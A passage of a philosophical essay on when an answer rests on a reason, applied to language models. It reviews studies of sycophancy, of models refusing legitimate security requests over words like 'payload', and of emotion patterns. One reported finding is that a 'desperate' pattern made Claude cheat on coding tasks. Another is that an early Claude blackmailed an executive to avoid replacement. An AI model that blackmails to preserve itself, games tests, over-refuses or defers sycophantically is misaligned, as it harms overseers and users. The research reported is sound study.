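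This is the reverse of how testimony should count. A professor's opinion deserves more weight than a beginner's, and the same weight whether the professor or someone else reports it. The experts' opinions gave the wrong options some support, but they seem to have changed many answers for the wrong reason. These cases lack only a citation of the opinion, which the models could not give because the experimenters told them to reply with a single letter.

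Newer models do better at giving more weight to reliable sources. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) studied sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users, in GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The study took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim that a tempting wrong option was right, and varied who made the claim. Experts, reference works and lookup tools changed the models' answers far more often than users did. When the prompt gave a source's past accuracy, models followed more accurate sources more often. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's option.

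The two studies used different signs of reliability, which may explain part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues' users vouched for themselves, which a sensible reader might discount more readily than a stated track record. But a response that grows with reliability does not prove uptake, because phrases such as "authoritative reference" could make agreement more likely by association, much as the word "contamination" might count against any supplier named nearby.

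Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the models were seeking the user's approval. They told a model that its score depended only on factual correctness, and that either the user or only a private grader would see its answer. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models agree in order to please a user who is watching, but training could still have instilled a habit of agreeing that persists when there is nobody to please. The models did follow an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, which suggests that they still give the user's claims some extra weight.

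In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much an opinion changes a model's answer because it comes from the user. They asked models how likely an outcome was, given some evidence, in three versions of a prompt: one with no opinion, one with an unnamed third party's opinion, and one with the same opinion from the user. The difference between the answers to the last two versions is the effect of attributing the opinion to the user. They found this effect in tasks about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and what different cultures consider acceptable. The comparison is imperfect because a user who mentions only one outside opinion may seem to share it.

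Atwell and colleagues also asked each model for the probabilities that Bayes' rule requires, to check whether its final estimate followed from its own assumptions. For models that already gave evidence too much weight, the user's opinion usually increased the error. A model that gives evidence too little weight can end up nearer the correct estimate when a user pushes it in that direction. They call this being right for the wrong reason. It closely resembles deviance because the user's opinion was evidence and the model reached roughly the estimate that evidence supported, but it did so under pressure from the user.

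Some definitions of sycophancy make no exception for good testimony. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires that a model's answers never change when a claim of authority is added to the prompt, and always change when the evidence changes. By this standard, a model that rightly defers to a qualified pharmacist is sycophantic. A change in any direction also satisfies the second requirement. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured how steeply the expressed confidence of 18 models rises with the confidence implied by the user's question. This slope measures how far a model follows its users, but not whether it has good grounds to.

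A model may also score low on sycophancy because it rarely changes its answer, whatever the source. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position only 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 also followed a reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, and on half of these questions the source was correcting a mistake. Instructions not to defer to users also made the models less responsive to good sources.

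Agreeing with users and accepting corrections from reliable sources seem to depend on some of the same weights. In two small open models, the researchers set to zero 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users. The models then agreed with users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, while their general abilities stayed about the same. When the researchers selected weights using only reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. They conclude that factual sycophancy is ordinary updating that relies too heavily on the user's word. If so, a user's opinion may often be a reason for the model's answer, even though it influences the answer more than it should. But the shared weights could also belong to a cruder process that favours whatever the prompt asserts. The models' sensitivity to a source's track record is better evidence than this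 overlap that they weigh claims.

*Bias Beware*, a study of product recommendations, comes close to the supplier example. It reports that social proof, the suggestion that other people favour a product, consistently made models recommend it more often, while wording that suggested scarcity or exclusivity had the opposite effect. Popularity is some evidence of quality, so a model that cites a product's popularity may be recommending it for that reason, or may just be responding to sales talk. The experiment shows that the wording has an effect but doesn't separate these explanations.

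### Alarming words and emotional states

Alarming words can make models refuse harmless requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing terms such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", but 11.2% of equivalent prompts without such terms. The gap persisted even when users said explicitly that they had authorisation.

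*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for why models refuse some harmless requests. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, but those requests also contain harmless wording, such as the phrase "step-by-step instructions" in a request for instructions for building a bomb. A model can learn to associate this wording with refusal too. In the paper's experiments, the harmless requests that models refused produced internal states closer to those produced by such wording than the harmless requests that models accepted did.

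Such refusals could come from the word route, if "payload" directly makes a refusal more likely, or from the caution route, if it first makes the model more cautious in general. Either way, these are not deviant cases, because a harmless request is no reason to refuse. But suppose someone asks for a payload to attack a hospital, and the model refuses, citing the danger to patients. The danger supports the refusal, and without the sentence making the request, there would have been nothing to refuse. If the word "payload" caused the refusal, this is a full deviant case, even though the refusal looks exemplary. Neither study tests for this, but the mistakes on harmless requests suggest that it happens.

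In a closer match to the climber, the content of a prompt would bring on an internal state, as the thought of letting go makes the climber nervous, and that state would then shift the answer. Psychologists have long studied the second step in people. For example, fear tends to make people avoid gambles even when it has nothing to do with them.

An early study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), put anxiety-inducing text before a test of social bias and found that it can induce bias. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, found that traumatic stories raised the anxiety that GPT-4 reported, and that mindfulness exercises lowered it again, though not to its starting level. These results concern the model's reports about itself, not its choices. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) offers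 less support for the caution route. Adding a fixed emotional opening to test questions usually changed average accuracy only slightly, and in no consistent direction. Close decisions, such as choosing a supplier, may be easier to influence than answers to questions with one right answer, but this is a guess.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared two ways of inducing emotions in Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. They offered it choices such as $5 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so a model that maximises expected winnings would take it. Without an induced emotion, the model gambled almost exactly when the gamble's average winnings exceeded the certain sum.

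In one condition, the prompt told the model to feel afraid, and it almost never gambled, however good the odds. In an example the researchers give, the model works out that the gamble is better but declines because the user wants it to show fear. Fear is a stated premise here and may well be the model's reason, so this case is more like an actor following a script than a climber losing his grip.

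In the other condition, the experimenters added a pattern of activity associated with fear directly to the model's internal states. The model became less willing to gamble, but still gambled more readily as the odds improved. In its reasoning, it took on an emotional tone instead of discussing fear as a consideration. This is much more like nerves, though the effects were smaller and less reliable, and no premise caused the fear because the experimenters had added it.

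*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that a premise can change a model's internal state. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and identified the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They then gave it messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and varied only the dose. The fear patterns became stronger as the dose became dangerous, so the model must have been responding to the content of the message. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that the model feels anything.

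The caution route also requires such a state to last from the premise to the answer. In another test, a user said that a marriage had been going either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described an anniversary party in identical words. The model's later layers still carried the difference while processing the party description, and the difference was pronounced just before the reply. But the patterns generally followed the emotion relevant to the current passage and did not persist like a mood.

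The patterns also affect choices. The researchers had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding a "blissful" pattern while the model processed an activity's description raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding a "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. But since they added the pattern while the model processed the option's own description, this is more like making an activity sound pleasant than like a bad mood affecting an unrelated choice.

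Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes cases closer to the climber's. In one test, Claude worked on programming tasks with requirements it could not meet honestly. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made it cheat more often, sometimes with reasoning that seemed calm and methodical. A model on the caution route could likewise write a calm recommendation that shows no sign of caution.

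In the other test, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. In one run, the "desperate" pattern spiked as the model reasoned about how little time remained and decided to blackmail him. Strengthening this pattern raised the blackmail rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. A strong "anger" pattern led the model to reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave up its only leverage.

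If the model aims to avoid replacement, the news is a reason for blackmail, although the moral reasons against it are far stronger. As in the climber's story, the model's reasoning cites its situation, the same situation seems to bring on the desperate state, and that state makes blackmail more likely. But the model also worked out that it had leverage, which might have led to blackmail without any desperation. Adding calm from outside doesn't settle the question, because calm may have effects of its own. A better test would leave the news in the emails but hold the "desperate" pattern at the level it would have had without the news.

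## What must be added to causation for an action to be done for a reason?

Experiments of this kind can trace a route from premise to answer, but they don't show which routes make the premise a reason. Philosophers of action have faced the same question about people since Davidson published the climber case. Most of their answers add a condition to the causal chain. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can state such a condition, and others deny that reasons are causes.

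### Proximate causes

The simplest repair says that nothing like the climber's nervousness may come between an agent's mental states and the movement they cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Alfred Mele appealed in 1992 to proximate causes, the ones immediately before their effects. On his account, an action is intentional only if forming the intention to do it is its proximate cause. Myles Brand, whom Keil quotes, required "no causal space between the mental antecedent and the beginning of the physiological chain". The climber fails this condition even if he formed an intention to let go, because his nervousness still comes between that intention and the movement of his hands.

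Taken literally, the condition also excludes ordinary actions. Keil points out that there is normally a gap between an intention and the movement it causes, yet the movement is still intentional. Brand would have to say what may fill the gap. John Bishop also doubted that the idea of a next cause makes any more sense than that of a next point on a line.

Dorothy Mitchell tried to rule out deviant causation by appealing to intentions that arise almost at the moment of acting, so that nerves have no time to interfere. In *Actions, Intentions, and Awareness and Causal Deviancy*, Magill recounts Bishop's reply that even such an intention could make the agent move involuntarily. Magill adds that reasons recommend actions or count against them. A state that leaves the agent no chance to hold back comes too late to do either.

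In 2003, Mele considered the points at which nerves could interfere. The climber's brain may never send the signal to let go, or the signal may fail to reach his muscles. His fingers may also start to open as he intends, and the feeling of their moving may then unnerve him so that his grip fails. Mele held that the climber does not perform the action of dropping his partner in any of these cases, because the final movement is not a continuation of one that his intention was directing. He also imagined agents whose motor systems shut down whenever something interferes with normal guidance. Nerves could never make such an agent drop anyone, but Mele left open whether humans are built that way. Keil objects that a causal theory has to explain what control is without using the idea of an agent who controls things, which is much harder than seeing that the climber has lost control.

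In the supplier example, a judgement that B's vials are unsafe would have to produce the recommendation with no general caution in between. But every computation in a network passes through many layers, so the condition must specify which intermediate steps make the causal chain deviant.

### Causing an action through content

In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser requires a mental state to cause and explain a basic action in virtue of the state's content. The climber's intention fails this test because it works through his nervousness, which has no content of its own. An intention to raise an arm also works through nerve signals that have no content, but these signals belong to a lower level of description, where they are how the intention causes the movement. At the level of everyday psychology, there is only the intention and the rising arm. Nervousness does belong to the everyday level,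 so it counts as a real intermediary.

Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, replies that the content of the climber's thought does explain why he loses his grip. He becomes nervous because of what he is thinking of doing, and an intention to have a drink after the climb would not have unnerved him. It is also no coincidence that nervousness loosens his grip, since sudden affection for his partner at home might have tightened it.

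McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, suggests a more exact condition, taken from Stephen Yablo's work on causation. A cause should be specific enough to produce its effect, but no more specific than the effect requires. Yablo's example is Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. When she pecks at a scarlet triangle, its redness is the cause, because a crimson triangle would have worked too. Similarly, McDonnell argues that the climber's thought unnerves him because it is a thought of wilfully harming someone, not because it is about ropes or grips. Other thoughts of that sort would have had the same effect, so it is a fluke that this one matched what his hands then did.

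This partly answers Di Nucci, since it accepts that content matters but denies that the right part of the content causes the effect. One objection is that people say hemlock killed Socrates, though other poisons would have killed him too. McDonnell suggests that a theory of action can require this kind of fit between cause and effect without requiring it of all causes. A harder case is a climber with a phobia so particular that only the thought of loosening his hold on a rope unnerves him. That thought is exactly as specific as the effect requires, yet when it makes him let go, he doesn't do so on purpose.

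For the model, the condition would require the audit to affect the recommendation because of what it found about B's vials. If news of contamination in any product would have led to the same recommendation, the audit's finding was not the reason for it.

### Sensitivity and feedback

The phobic climber's hands still don't follow his intention in any detail. Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and Michael Smith built their accounts on this missing sensitivity. In Bishop's version, which Keil quotes, "had the agent's intention differed in content, the resulting behavior would have differed correspondingly". An agent's movements should also respond to information about what needs doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the nervous climber would not open his hands differently if the rope turned out to be stickier, or change what he did if he realised that a safety latch fastened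 the rope to his hips.

The climber's case has simple counterfactual dependence, but to meet this condition, his movements would also have to vary with what he wants to do and what doing it requires.

Keil thinks a condition about how behaviour would vary goes beyond Davidson's theory, which is only about particular events and their causes. The condition also requires knowledge that agents don't have while deciding what to do. These may be good reasons not to call the condition a repair of Davidson's theory, but they don't show that it sorts the cases wrongly.

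A second agent who relays the signals creates a more serious difficulty. Suppose a neuroscientist reads a woman's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce the movements she intends, so that whichever arm she means to raise goes up. The movements are perfectly sensitive to her intentions, yet it seems wrong to say that she makes them, since the neuroscientist decides each time whether to carry out her intention.

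When a person's intention causes her movement by way of a neuroscientist's intentions, she fails to act. Her inability to rely on the neuroscientist doesn't explain this, because movements can be intentional even when they depend on luck. Peacocke imagined a person whose nerve signals stay unscrambled only because a certain substance happens to be in the brain. While the substance is there, the person's movements are still intentional. So he added a condition that the chain from intention to movement must not run through another person's intentions.

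Bishop answered with the case of a patient who moves with the aid of a device that has parts outside the skull. A wire breaks, and someone holds the ends together until a technician can solder them. The patient's movements now depend on what another person intends to do, but they are still the patient's actions. Bishop preferred a condition about feedback, the information from muscles and senses that lets someone correct a movement under way. If feedback goes to anyone, it must go to the agent. The person holding the wires doesn't intercept any feedback, whereas a neuroscientist who monitors and adjusts the woman's movements does.

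Magill points out that some actions are too quick for feedback. If the neuroscientist detects a woman's intention to blink and triggers the blink, no feedback goes to the wrong person, so Bishop's condition does not exclude the case. Magill therefore returns to Peacocke's condition and defends it against the broken-wire case. The patient's movement depends on the helper's intention to hold the wire, but the signal travels through the wire and not through that intention. The neuroscientist, by contrast, has to learn what the woman intends and then form an intention to bring it about. This distinction seems right, but it does not follow from sensitivity and has to be added as a separate condition.

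A sensitive model would have recommended B if the audit had found the contamination in A's vials, or if it had cleared B. If a pharmacist read the model's judgement and then decided for herself whether to write the recommendation, it would be hers, however closely it matched the model's.

### Guidance while acting

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that no list of earlier causes could separate actions from mere movements. One of his examples is a man at a party who is supposed to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery, but is so nervous that his hands shake and he spills it by accident. Frankfurt thought the difference depends on whether the person guides the movement while it is happening.

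Frankfurt explained guidance in terms of correction. Behaviour is purposive when something would correct its course if other forces interfered, and it is an action when the person himself guides it. The corrections need not occur. In a passage that Di Nucci quotes, Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and does nothing, but he still guides the car because he is ready and able to intervene. The nervous climber isn't guiding his hands in this way. If his fingers had stuck to the rope, he would not have worked them free in order to drop his partner.

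Kieran Setiya combines guidance with a causal theory by requiring that the agent's desire "not only causes but continues to guide behaviour towards its object" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This version explains more about reasons than Frankfurt's does. Larry guides his walk to Gus the Barber whether he wants the haircut or the cream soda, so guidance alone doesn't reveal why he went. But if the desire for a haircut is guiding him, he should turn back when he hears that Gus has stopped cutting hair, even if Gus still sells soda.

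Quick actions are a problem here too, because nobody can correct a blink once it has started. A defender could say that brain signals guide the blink by fixing its course in advance, but Frankfurt wanted to explain action without relying on what comes before it. Agents also can't always guide the effects of their actions. John Searle required an intention to remain effective throughout an action, and Keil replies that a gunman can do nothing more to carry out his intention once the bullet is in the air. Since people do kill intentionally with guns, the requirement can only sensibly apply to the gunman's own movements.

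A model writes its recommendation one token at a time, so something could guide it as it writes. For the audit to be the reason, concern about unsafe vials would have to keep guiding the text and correct a sentence that began to favour B. A general preference for A, the current supplier, might make the same correction, so the guidance would have to be towards safe vials and not just towards A.

### Attention, motor control and flexibility

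Other philosophers use the psychology of control to explain what the climber lacks, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three such accounts. Wayne Wu argues that deviant cases involve a lack of attention. Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie locate the failure in motor intentions, which settle the fine detail of a movement, rather than in intentions to do something later or now. Joshua Shepherd appeals to the causal pathways that make agency flexible. The climber plausibly lacks what each account requires. He may be thinking hard about letting go, but he isn't directing his attention to opening his hands, no motor intention specifies how his fingers should move, and his nervousness bypasses his normal ability to adapt to circumstances.

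An example of Magill's counts somewhat against the attention account. You feel a cramp coming on in your knee and go to the stairs to step on and off the bottom one. But you become absorbed in another problem and climb halfway up without noticing. Magill counts this as climbing the stairs intentionally, since your movements had the coordination that climbing needs. Wu could reply that you were still taking in where each step was, and that this is enough attention. The other two accounts seem to fit the case well, because your motor control was working normally. But you had no reason to go up the stairs, so skilled and flexible control is not enough for acting for a reason, even if it is enough for acting.

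A language model has no muscles, but these accounts would still require the audit's bearing on the recommendation to shape it in detail, for example by determining what new information would reverse it. A network's attention mechanism could give the audit sentence a lot of weight without satisfying Wu's condition, since the word "contamination" could receive the same weight on the word route.

### Matching the agent's plan

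The case of the pigs needs a different treatment from the case of the climber's nerves. Mele and Paul Moser require an intentional result to come about roughly as the agent planned, a condition much like the repair that Davidson found in Armstrong. The result doesn't have to follow the plan exactly. In an example from Carl Ginet that Keil discusses, a footballer's shot brushes the goalkeeper's hands on its way into the net, and the footballer still scores intentionally, though he didn't plan on the touch.

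This works at best for consequential deviance. The climber probably has no plan for how his fingers will open, so nervousness can't make them depart from one. Nervousness can even be part of the plan. In a story of Peacocke's that Magill retells, Freud's servant decides on Monday to break his master's vase on Wednesday, knowing that once he picks it up he will become so nervous that he drops it. By Wednesday he has forgotten about the nervousness and means to break the vase in the ordinary way, but when he picks it up, he drops it out of nervousness. Peacocke says that releasing the vase was intentional relative to Monday's intention but not to Wednesday's. Magill replies that the servant intended his grip to fail, but that its failing was not something he did. The event therefore matched Monday's plan exactly without being an action of letting go.

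In the supplier example, a requirement that events match the plan would apply only to what happens after the model answers. It would rule out the case in which the clerk loses the recommendation, but not any of the ways the audit might have produced that recommendation.

### Can anyone say what the right way is?

Davidson said only that reasons must cause actions "in the right way", and Keil sets out Davidson's argument for saying no more. If someone completed a list of conditions that excluded every deviant chain, there would be an intentional action of a certain type whenever those conditions held. This would be a strict law linking mind and behaviour, of the kind Davidson rejected. The law would also make it unnecessary to mention causes. Davidson called having to mention them "a cloak for ignorance", meaning that we talk of causes when we lack detailed laws.

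Keil defends this pessimism by arguing that our intentions specify little. Flaubert never says whether Emma Bovary has a mole on her right shoulder, so there is no fact about whether she has one. Intentions have similar gaps, but actual events do not. The gunman's intention included nothing about pigs, so their arrival did not contradict it. Almost every action involves details that the agent never considered, and nothing in the intention marks some of them as deviant in advance.

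The agent can often tell afterwards, though. "I didn't mean to do it like that" may be true even if the agent had never thought about the possibility. Keil concludes that a deviant chain departs from the intention as the agent would spell it out in hindsight. The agent can't just say whatever is convenient, because their earlier state of mind already settled how they would have answered if someone had warned them. Keil borrows Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have acted differently if they had known of the complication beforehand, and the footballer would have taken the same shot.

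Lumer's test works better for the gunman than for the climber. A ruthless enough climber, told that his nerves were about to loosen his grip, might have been glad and changed nothing. He would pass the test, but losing his grip would still not be something he did. To apply a similar test to the model, we would check whether its state at the time already settled how it would judge the route from the audit to its answer. A later statement that it had meant to rely on the audit would not be enough, since that statement would be newly generated text.

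Davidson's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than his despair suggests, because it is directed at a strict law with no exceptions. Keil himself says that people can form and carry out intentions in a world with only rough regularities. A condition that sorts most cases correctly could therefore be useful even if none sorts them all.

Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, thinks no single criterion is needed. In a passage that Schlosser quotes, he writes that every type of action "carries its own criteria of rightness with respect to causal chains". When a climber lets go of a rope, it matters that he controls his hands. When someone kicks a ball, many of the leg's movements don't respond to any wish to move it in just that way, but this doesn't count against the kick. Curling a free kick as David Beckham did has different criteria from either.

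Schlosser replies that nobody ever required each small movement of the leg to respond to the intention, only the kick as a whole. The same is true of the climber's hands, so the two cases don't need different treatment. He also objects that Tännsjö never states the criteria for kicking or for curling the ball. This is fair, because separate criteria are of little use until someone states them. But if Tännsjö is right, we can judge the supplier case without first solving the climber's. We would only need to say what recommending a supplier on the basis of an audit involves, and the model would have to meet that standard.

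### Explaining actions without mental causes

Those who reject the causal theory see its trouble with deviant chains as a sign of a deeper mistake. Teleologists explain an action by its goal and deny that citing the goal is a way of citing causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon with the answer to Davidson's Challenge that uses Mary's asparagus. They hold that the facts about when Mary would have left the asparagus depend on how her action aims at a goal, not on causal relations between her mental states and her movements. In the later *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) develops an account in which actions realise values and a reason explanation cites the value at which the behaviour aims.

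Teleologists can say that the climber's loosening grip had no goal, so it was not an action. But they have trouble proving this with counterfactuals, since his case also passes the simple test. They need to ask about different situations. Suppose he could have got rid of the weight only by pulling a lever. If he had been acting for that goal, he would have pulled the lever, whereas his nervousness would still have opened his hands. Even then, the test can miss a goal when a second one would have been enough by itself, just as the deletion test can miss the audit when the prompt also mentions a recall. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, judges the dispute a stalemate because causal theorists lack a causal account of deviance and teleologists have trouble with counterfactual situations.

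A teleologist would ask whether the model's recommendation aimed at supplying patients with safe vials. If so, the model should recommend whichever supplier serves that goal when the facts change.

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe started from what agents know. Someone writing on a board knows what they are writing without looking, while everyone else has to read it. She called this practical knowledge and, in a phrase from Aquinas, "the cause of what it understands". Some of her followers take this to mean a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than an efficient cause, which brings it about. When a man moves his arm to work a pump, and works the pump to fill a cistern, his grasp of how each step serves the next makes his movements a single action.

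*Deviant Formal Causation* (Paul 2011) explains why this seems to avoid the climber's problem. In the causal theory, an intention both represents a result and causes it, and these two roles are separable. On Anscombe's view, the agent's thought makes the movement an action of a certain kind, so an accidental movement can't be an action of that kind. The climber just finds that his hands have opened, and does not know his loosening grip as a step towards being rid of his partner.

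However, Paul argues that this view has its own form of deviance, and she adapts two of Anscombe's cases to show it. Two gardeners pump water into the cistern of a house, each knowing that the water is poisoned and that the evil politicians inside will drink it. One wants to kill them. The other wants to earn his pay and doesn't care what happens to them. Both know, without observing themselves, that they are poisoning the household. If this knowledge determines what they are intentionally doing, they are doing the same thing, although the poisoning is one man's aim and only a side effect of the other's work.

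An Anscombean might reply that the murderous gardener reasoned from the pumping to the poisoning to the result he wanted, while the indifferent gardener merely predicted that people would die. Paul answers that the indifferent gardener also took the poisoning into account and decided that he had good enough reason to go on, so the poisoning belongs in his practical reasoning too. The gardeners' desires don't settle the matter either, since a reluctant sadist might enjoy the deaths and still treat them as a side effect. Henry Sidgwick held that people intend everything they foresee, but Anscombe called this obviously incorrect, and it would abolish a distinction that much moral judgement relies on.

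Paul's own answer returns to causes. She takes an intention to be a commitment to a goal, and this commitment causes the agent to pursue the goal and to look for other means if the first ones fail. If the household switched to bottled water, the murderer would look for another way to poison them, while the indifferent gardener would keep filling the cistern. She allows that a more sophisticated version of Anscombe's view might account for the gardeners, but thinks it would still need efficient causes to explain why their arms move.

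Her argument applies to the model, which might represent that staying with A both avoids contaminated vials and keeps the existing arrangement. Anscombe's account would require the model to grasp its recommendation as a means to safe vials, but Paul's example of the gardeners shows that an agent can represent an outcome without aiming at it. The two aims would lead to different recommendations if A's vials turned out to be contaminated and B's clean.

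Di Nucci wants to replace the causal theory with an account of action based on control, which he understands as Frankfurt's guidance. The climber can't control his hands and the gunman can't control the pigs, which he thinks is why neither result seems intentional. If action requires control, having the right mental causes is not enough. In another of his examples, a gunman called Ian plans the exact path of his bullet. Halfway to the target, an invisible superhero takes over and steers the bullet along that same path. Everything goes to plan, but Di Nucci denies that Ian killed anyone, because he did not control the shot.

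Di Nucci concedes that a causal theorist might explain control in causal terms. Mele tried to do this for the coasting driver, who presumably lets the car coast because he wants to, and took this "because" to be causal. Di Nucci replies that the driver may want only to get home and have no desire about coasting. On Davidson's theory, the agent's belief has to concern the action under the description that makes it intentional, but neither the desire to get home nor the belief that driving will get him there is about coasting. So Di Nucci thinks that someone can coast intentionally without the mental cause that the theory requires.

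Control explains why the climber did not act better than it explains why Larry went to the barber, since Larry was equally in control whichever desire he acted on. In the supplier example, control would require that the model could steer its recommendation and correct it if something interfered. A model could do that whether the audit was its reason or changed the recommendation through the word, position or caution route.

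## What must be added for a belief or an answer to rest on a reason?

A language model's output is usually an answer to a question, which makes it more like a judgement than a bodily movement. When nervousness makes the climber loosen his grip, he performs no action. But a belief that comes about in an odd way is still a belief, and the same is true of a recommendation that comes from general caution. The problem is to say what they rest on. Epistemologists have written a lot about this problem for beliefs, and we can try their proposals on answers before settling whether models have beliefs.

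### The basing relation

Turri, in *Believing For a Reason*, imagines a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent evidence that the defendant is guilty. She ignores it and believes he is guilty because a coin she tossed landed heads. The evidence is a good reason for her belief, but it is not the reason she holds it. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it the basing relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most think that a belief is justified only if it is based on a good reason. On that view, the juror's belief is unjustified even though it is true.

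Most accounts of basing say that the reason must cause the belief, so deviant causal chains are a problem for them too. In Alvin Plantinga's example, you suddenly see Sylvia and believe that you see her. That belief rattles you, so you spill your tea, scald your leg and come to believe that your leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped cause the belief about your leg but is not your evidence for it.

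Unlike Sylvia's presence, which doesn't support any conclusion about your leg, the audit supports staying with supplier A. A case in Jewell's *Believing for Reasons* (2015) is closer to the audit in this respect. Someone hears thunder, becomes nervous, trips, and ends up looking at the sky, where there is lightning. Thunder is excellent evidence of lightning, and without it this person would not have looked up. But they believe there is lightning because they see it.

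A premise can also bring other reasons to mind. In Neta's *Basing Is Conjuring*, So-Hyun's friend Adede points and tells her to look at that Chinese Crested dog. So-Hyun has good grounds to trust Adede about dogs, but doesn't. The remark only makes her notice the dog and recall what Chinese Cresteds look like, and she identifies it by its looks. Adede's remark supports So-Hyun's belief that the dog is a Chinese Crested and helps to explain it, but isn't her reason for it. Similarly, the audit sentence might only make the network draw on A's years of good service. The recommendation would then have a good basis, but the model would be wrong to cite the audit.

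### Does a reason have to cause the belief?

Keith Lehrer's 1971 case of the superstitious lawyer challenges the assumption that reasons must be causes. The lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The evidence shows that the client committed seven of them, and everyone believes that he committed the eighth as well. The lawyer has complete faith in fortune-telling cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then goes back to the evidence and finds a complicated proof of this. He sees that the proof is sound, but he wants so badly for one person to have committed all eight murders that only his faith in the cards, not the proof, could convince him otherwise.

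Lehrer thought that the proof nevertheless gives the lawyer knowledge. If so, and if knowledge requires a belief based on good reasons, the lawyer's belief must rest on a proof that did not cause it. Likewise, the audit could be a model's reason for recommending A even if the model would have recommended A anyway, out of a fixed preference for current suppliers, as long as it also grasped how the audit bears on the choice. Some citations that look like ordinary unfaithfulness would then be correct.

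Marshall Swain tried to account for the lawyer's case while keeping a causal link between beliefs and reasons. He held that a belief can rest on a reason that did not cause it but would have caused it in the right circumstances. Suppose the cards had not influenced the lawyer, but he still had his proof and still believed his client was innocent. His wish for a single culprit could not have been blocking the belief in that case, so the proof would have caused it.

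Turri objects that a reason has to make a difference. If one pitcher wins a baseball game while an equally good one sits in the clubhouse, the second did not help win it, even if he would have won in the first one's place. Joseph Tolliver found another problem, using the example of a student who measures the length of a pendulum and calculates its period, the time it takes to swing. If she had held both beliefs without the measurement causing her belief about the length, her belief about the period would have caused it. So Swain's account implies that she bases her belief about the length on her belief about the period, which reverses her reasoning.

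Alvin Goldman doubted the original case. He thought it seems wrong to say that the lawyer knows his client is innocent, or is justified in believing it, if he believes it solely because of the cards. Turri agrees, but admits that he can't argue for this without assuming it. Jewell adds that the proof may be helping to sustain the belief after all. Suppose Johanna is holding up a piano, and Margot helps only as long as Johanna does, so the piano would fall without Johanna. Both are holding it, but a deletion test would miss Margot's contribution because the piano would stay up without her.

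Goldman's verdict fits the clinic's needs better than Lehrer's. The clinic wants to know what produced the model's advice, partly so that it can predict what the model will recommend next time. A consideration that had no influence can't explain the advice, even if the model grasped that consideration well.

### Direct causes

Kevin McCain rules out the Sylvia case by counting only direct causes. On his account, a belief rests on a set of reasons if three conditions hold. Each reason must be a direct cause of the belief. Each must also be an actual cause, so that changing it would change the belief in the circumstances as they are. Together, the reasons must be enough to sustain the belief if every other direct cause lost its influence.

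As Flowerree, in *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation*, explains, a cause is direct only relative to a chosen set of variables. X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed. For a model that samples its answers, we can write this as

P(Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)) ≠ P(Y | do(X = x′), do(Z = z))

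Here Z stands for all the other variables, and the inequality must hold for at least one choice of x, x′ and z. In McCain's illustration, faulty wiring causes a spark and the spark causes a fire. Once we fix whether there is a spark, changing the wiring makes no difference to the fire, so the wiring is not a direct cause. Likewise, once we fix whether your leg hurts, seeing Sylvia makes no difference to whether you believe it hurts, so your belief rests on the pain rather than on seeing her.

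The condition also excludes much ordinary reasoning. If Sally infers one conclusion from her premises and then uses it to infer another, the condition implies that her final belief does not rest on her original premises, because the intermediate conclusion stands in between. McCain accepts this and says the final belief depends on those premises without being based on them. Flowerree argues that evidence may never be a direct cause of belief at all, because people don't believe everything their evidence supports. They believe a conclusion only if the evidence makes it seem true to them and they are disposed to believe what seems true. Once we fix the seeming and the disposition, changing the evidence makes no difference to the belief.

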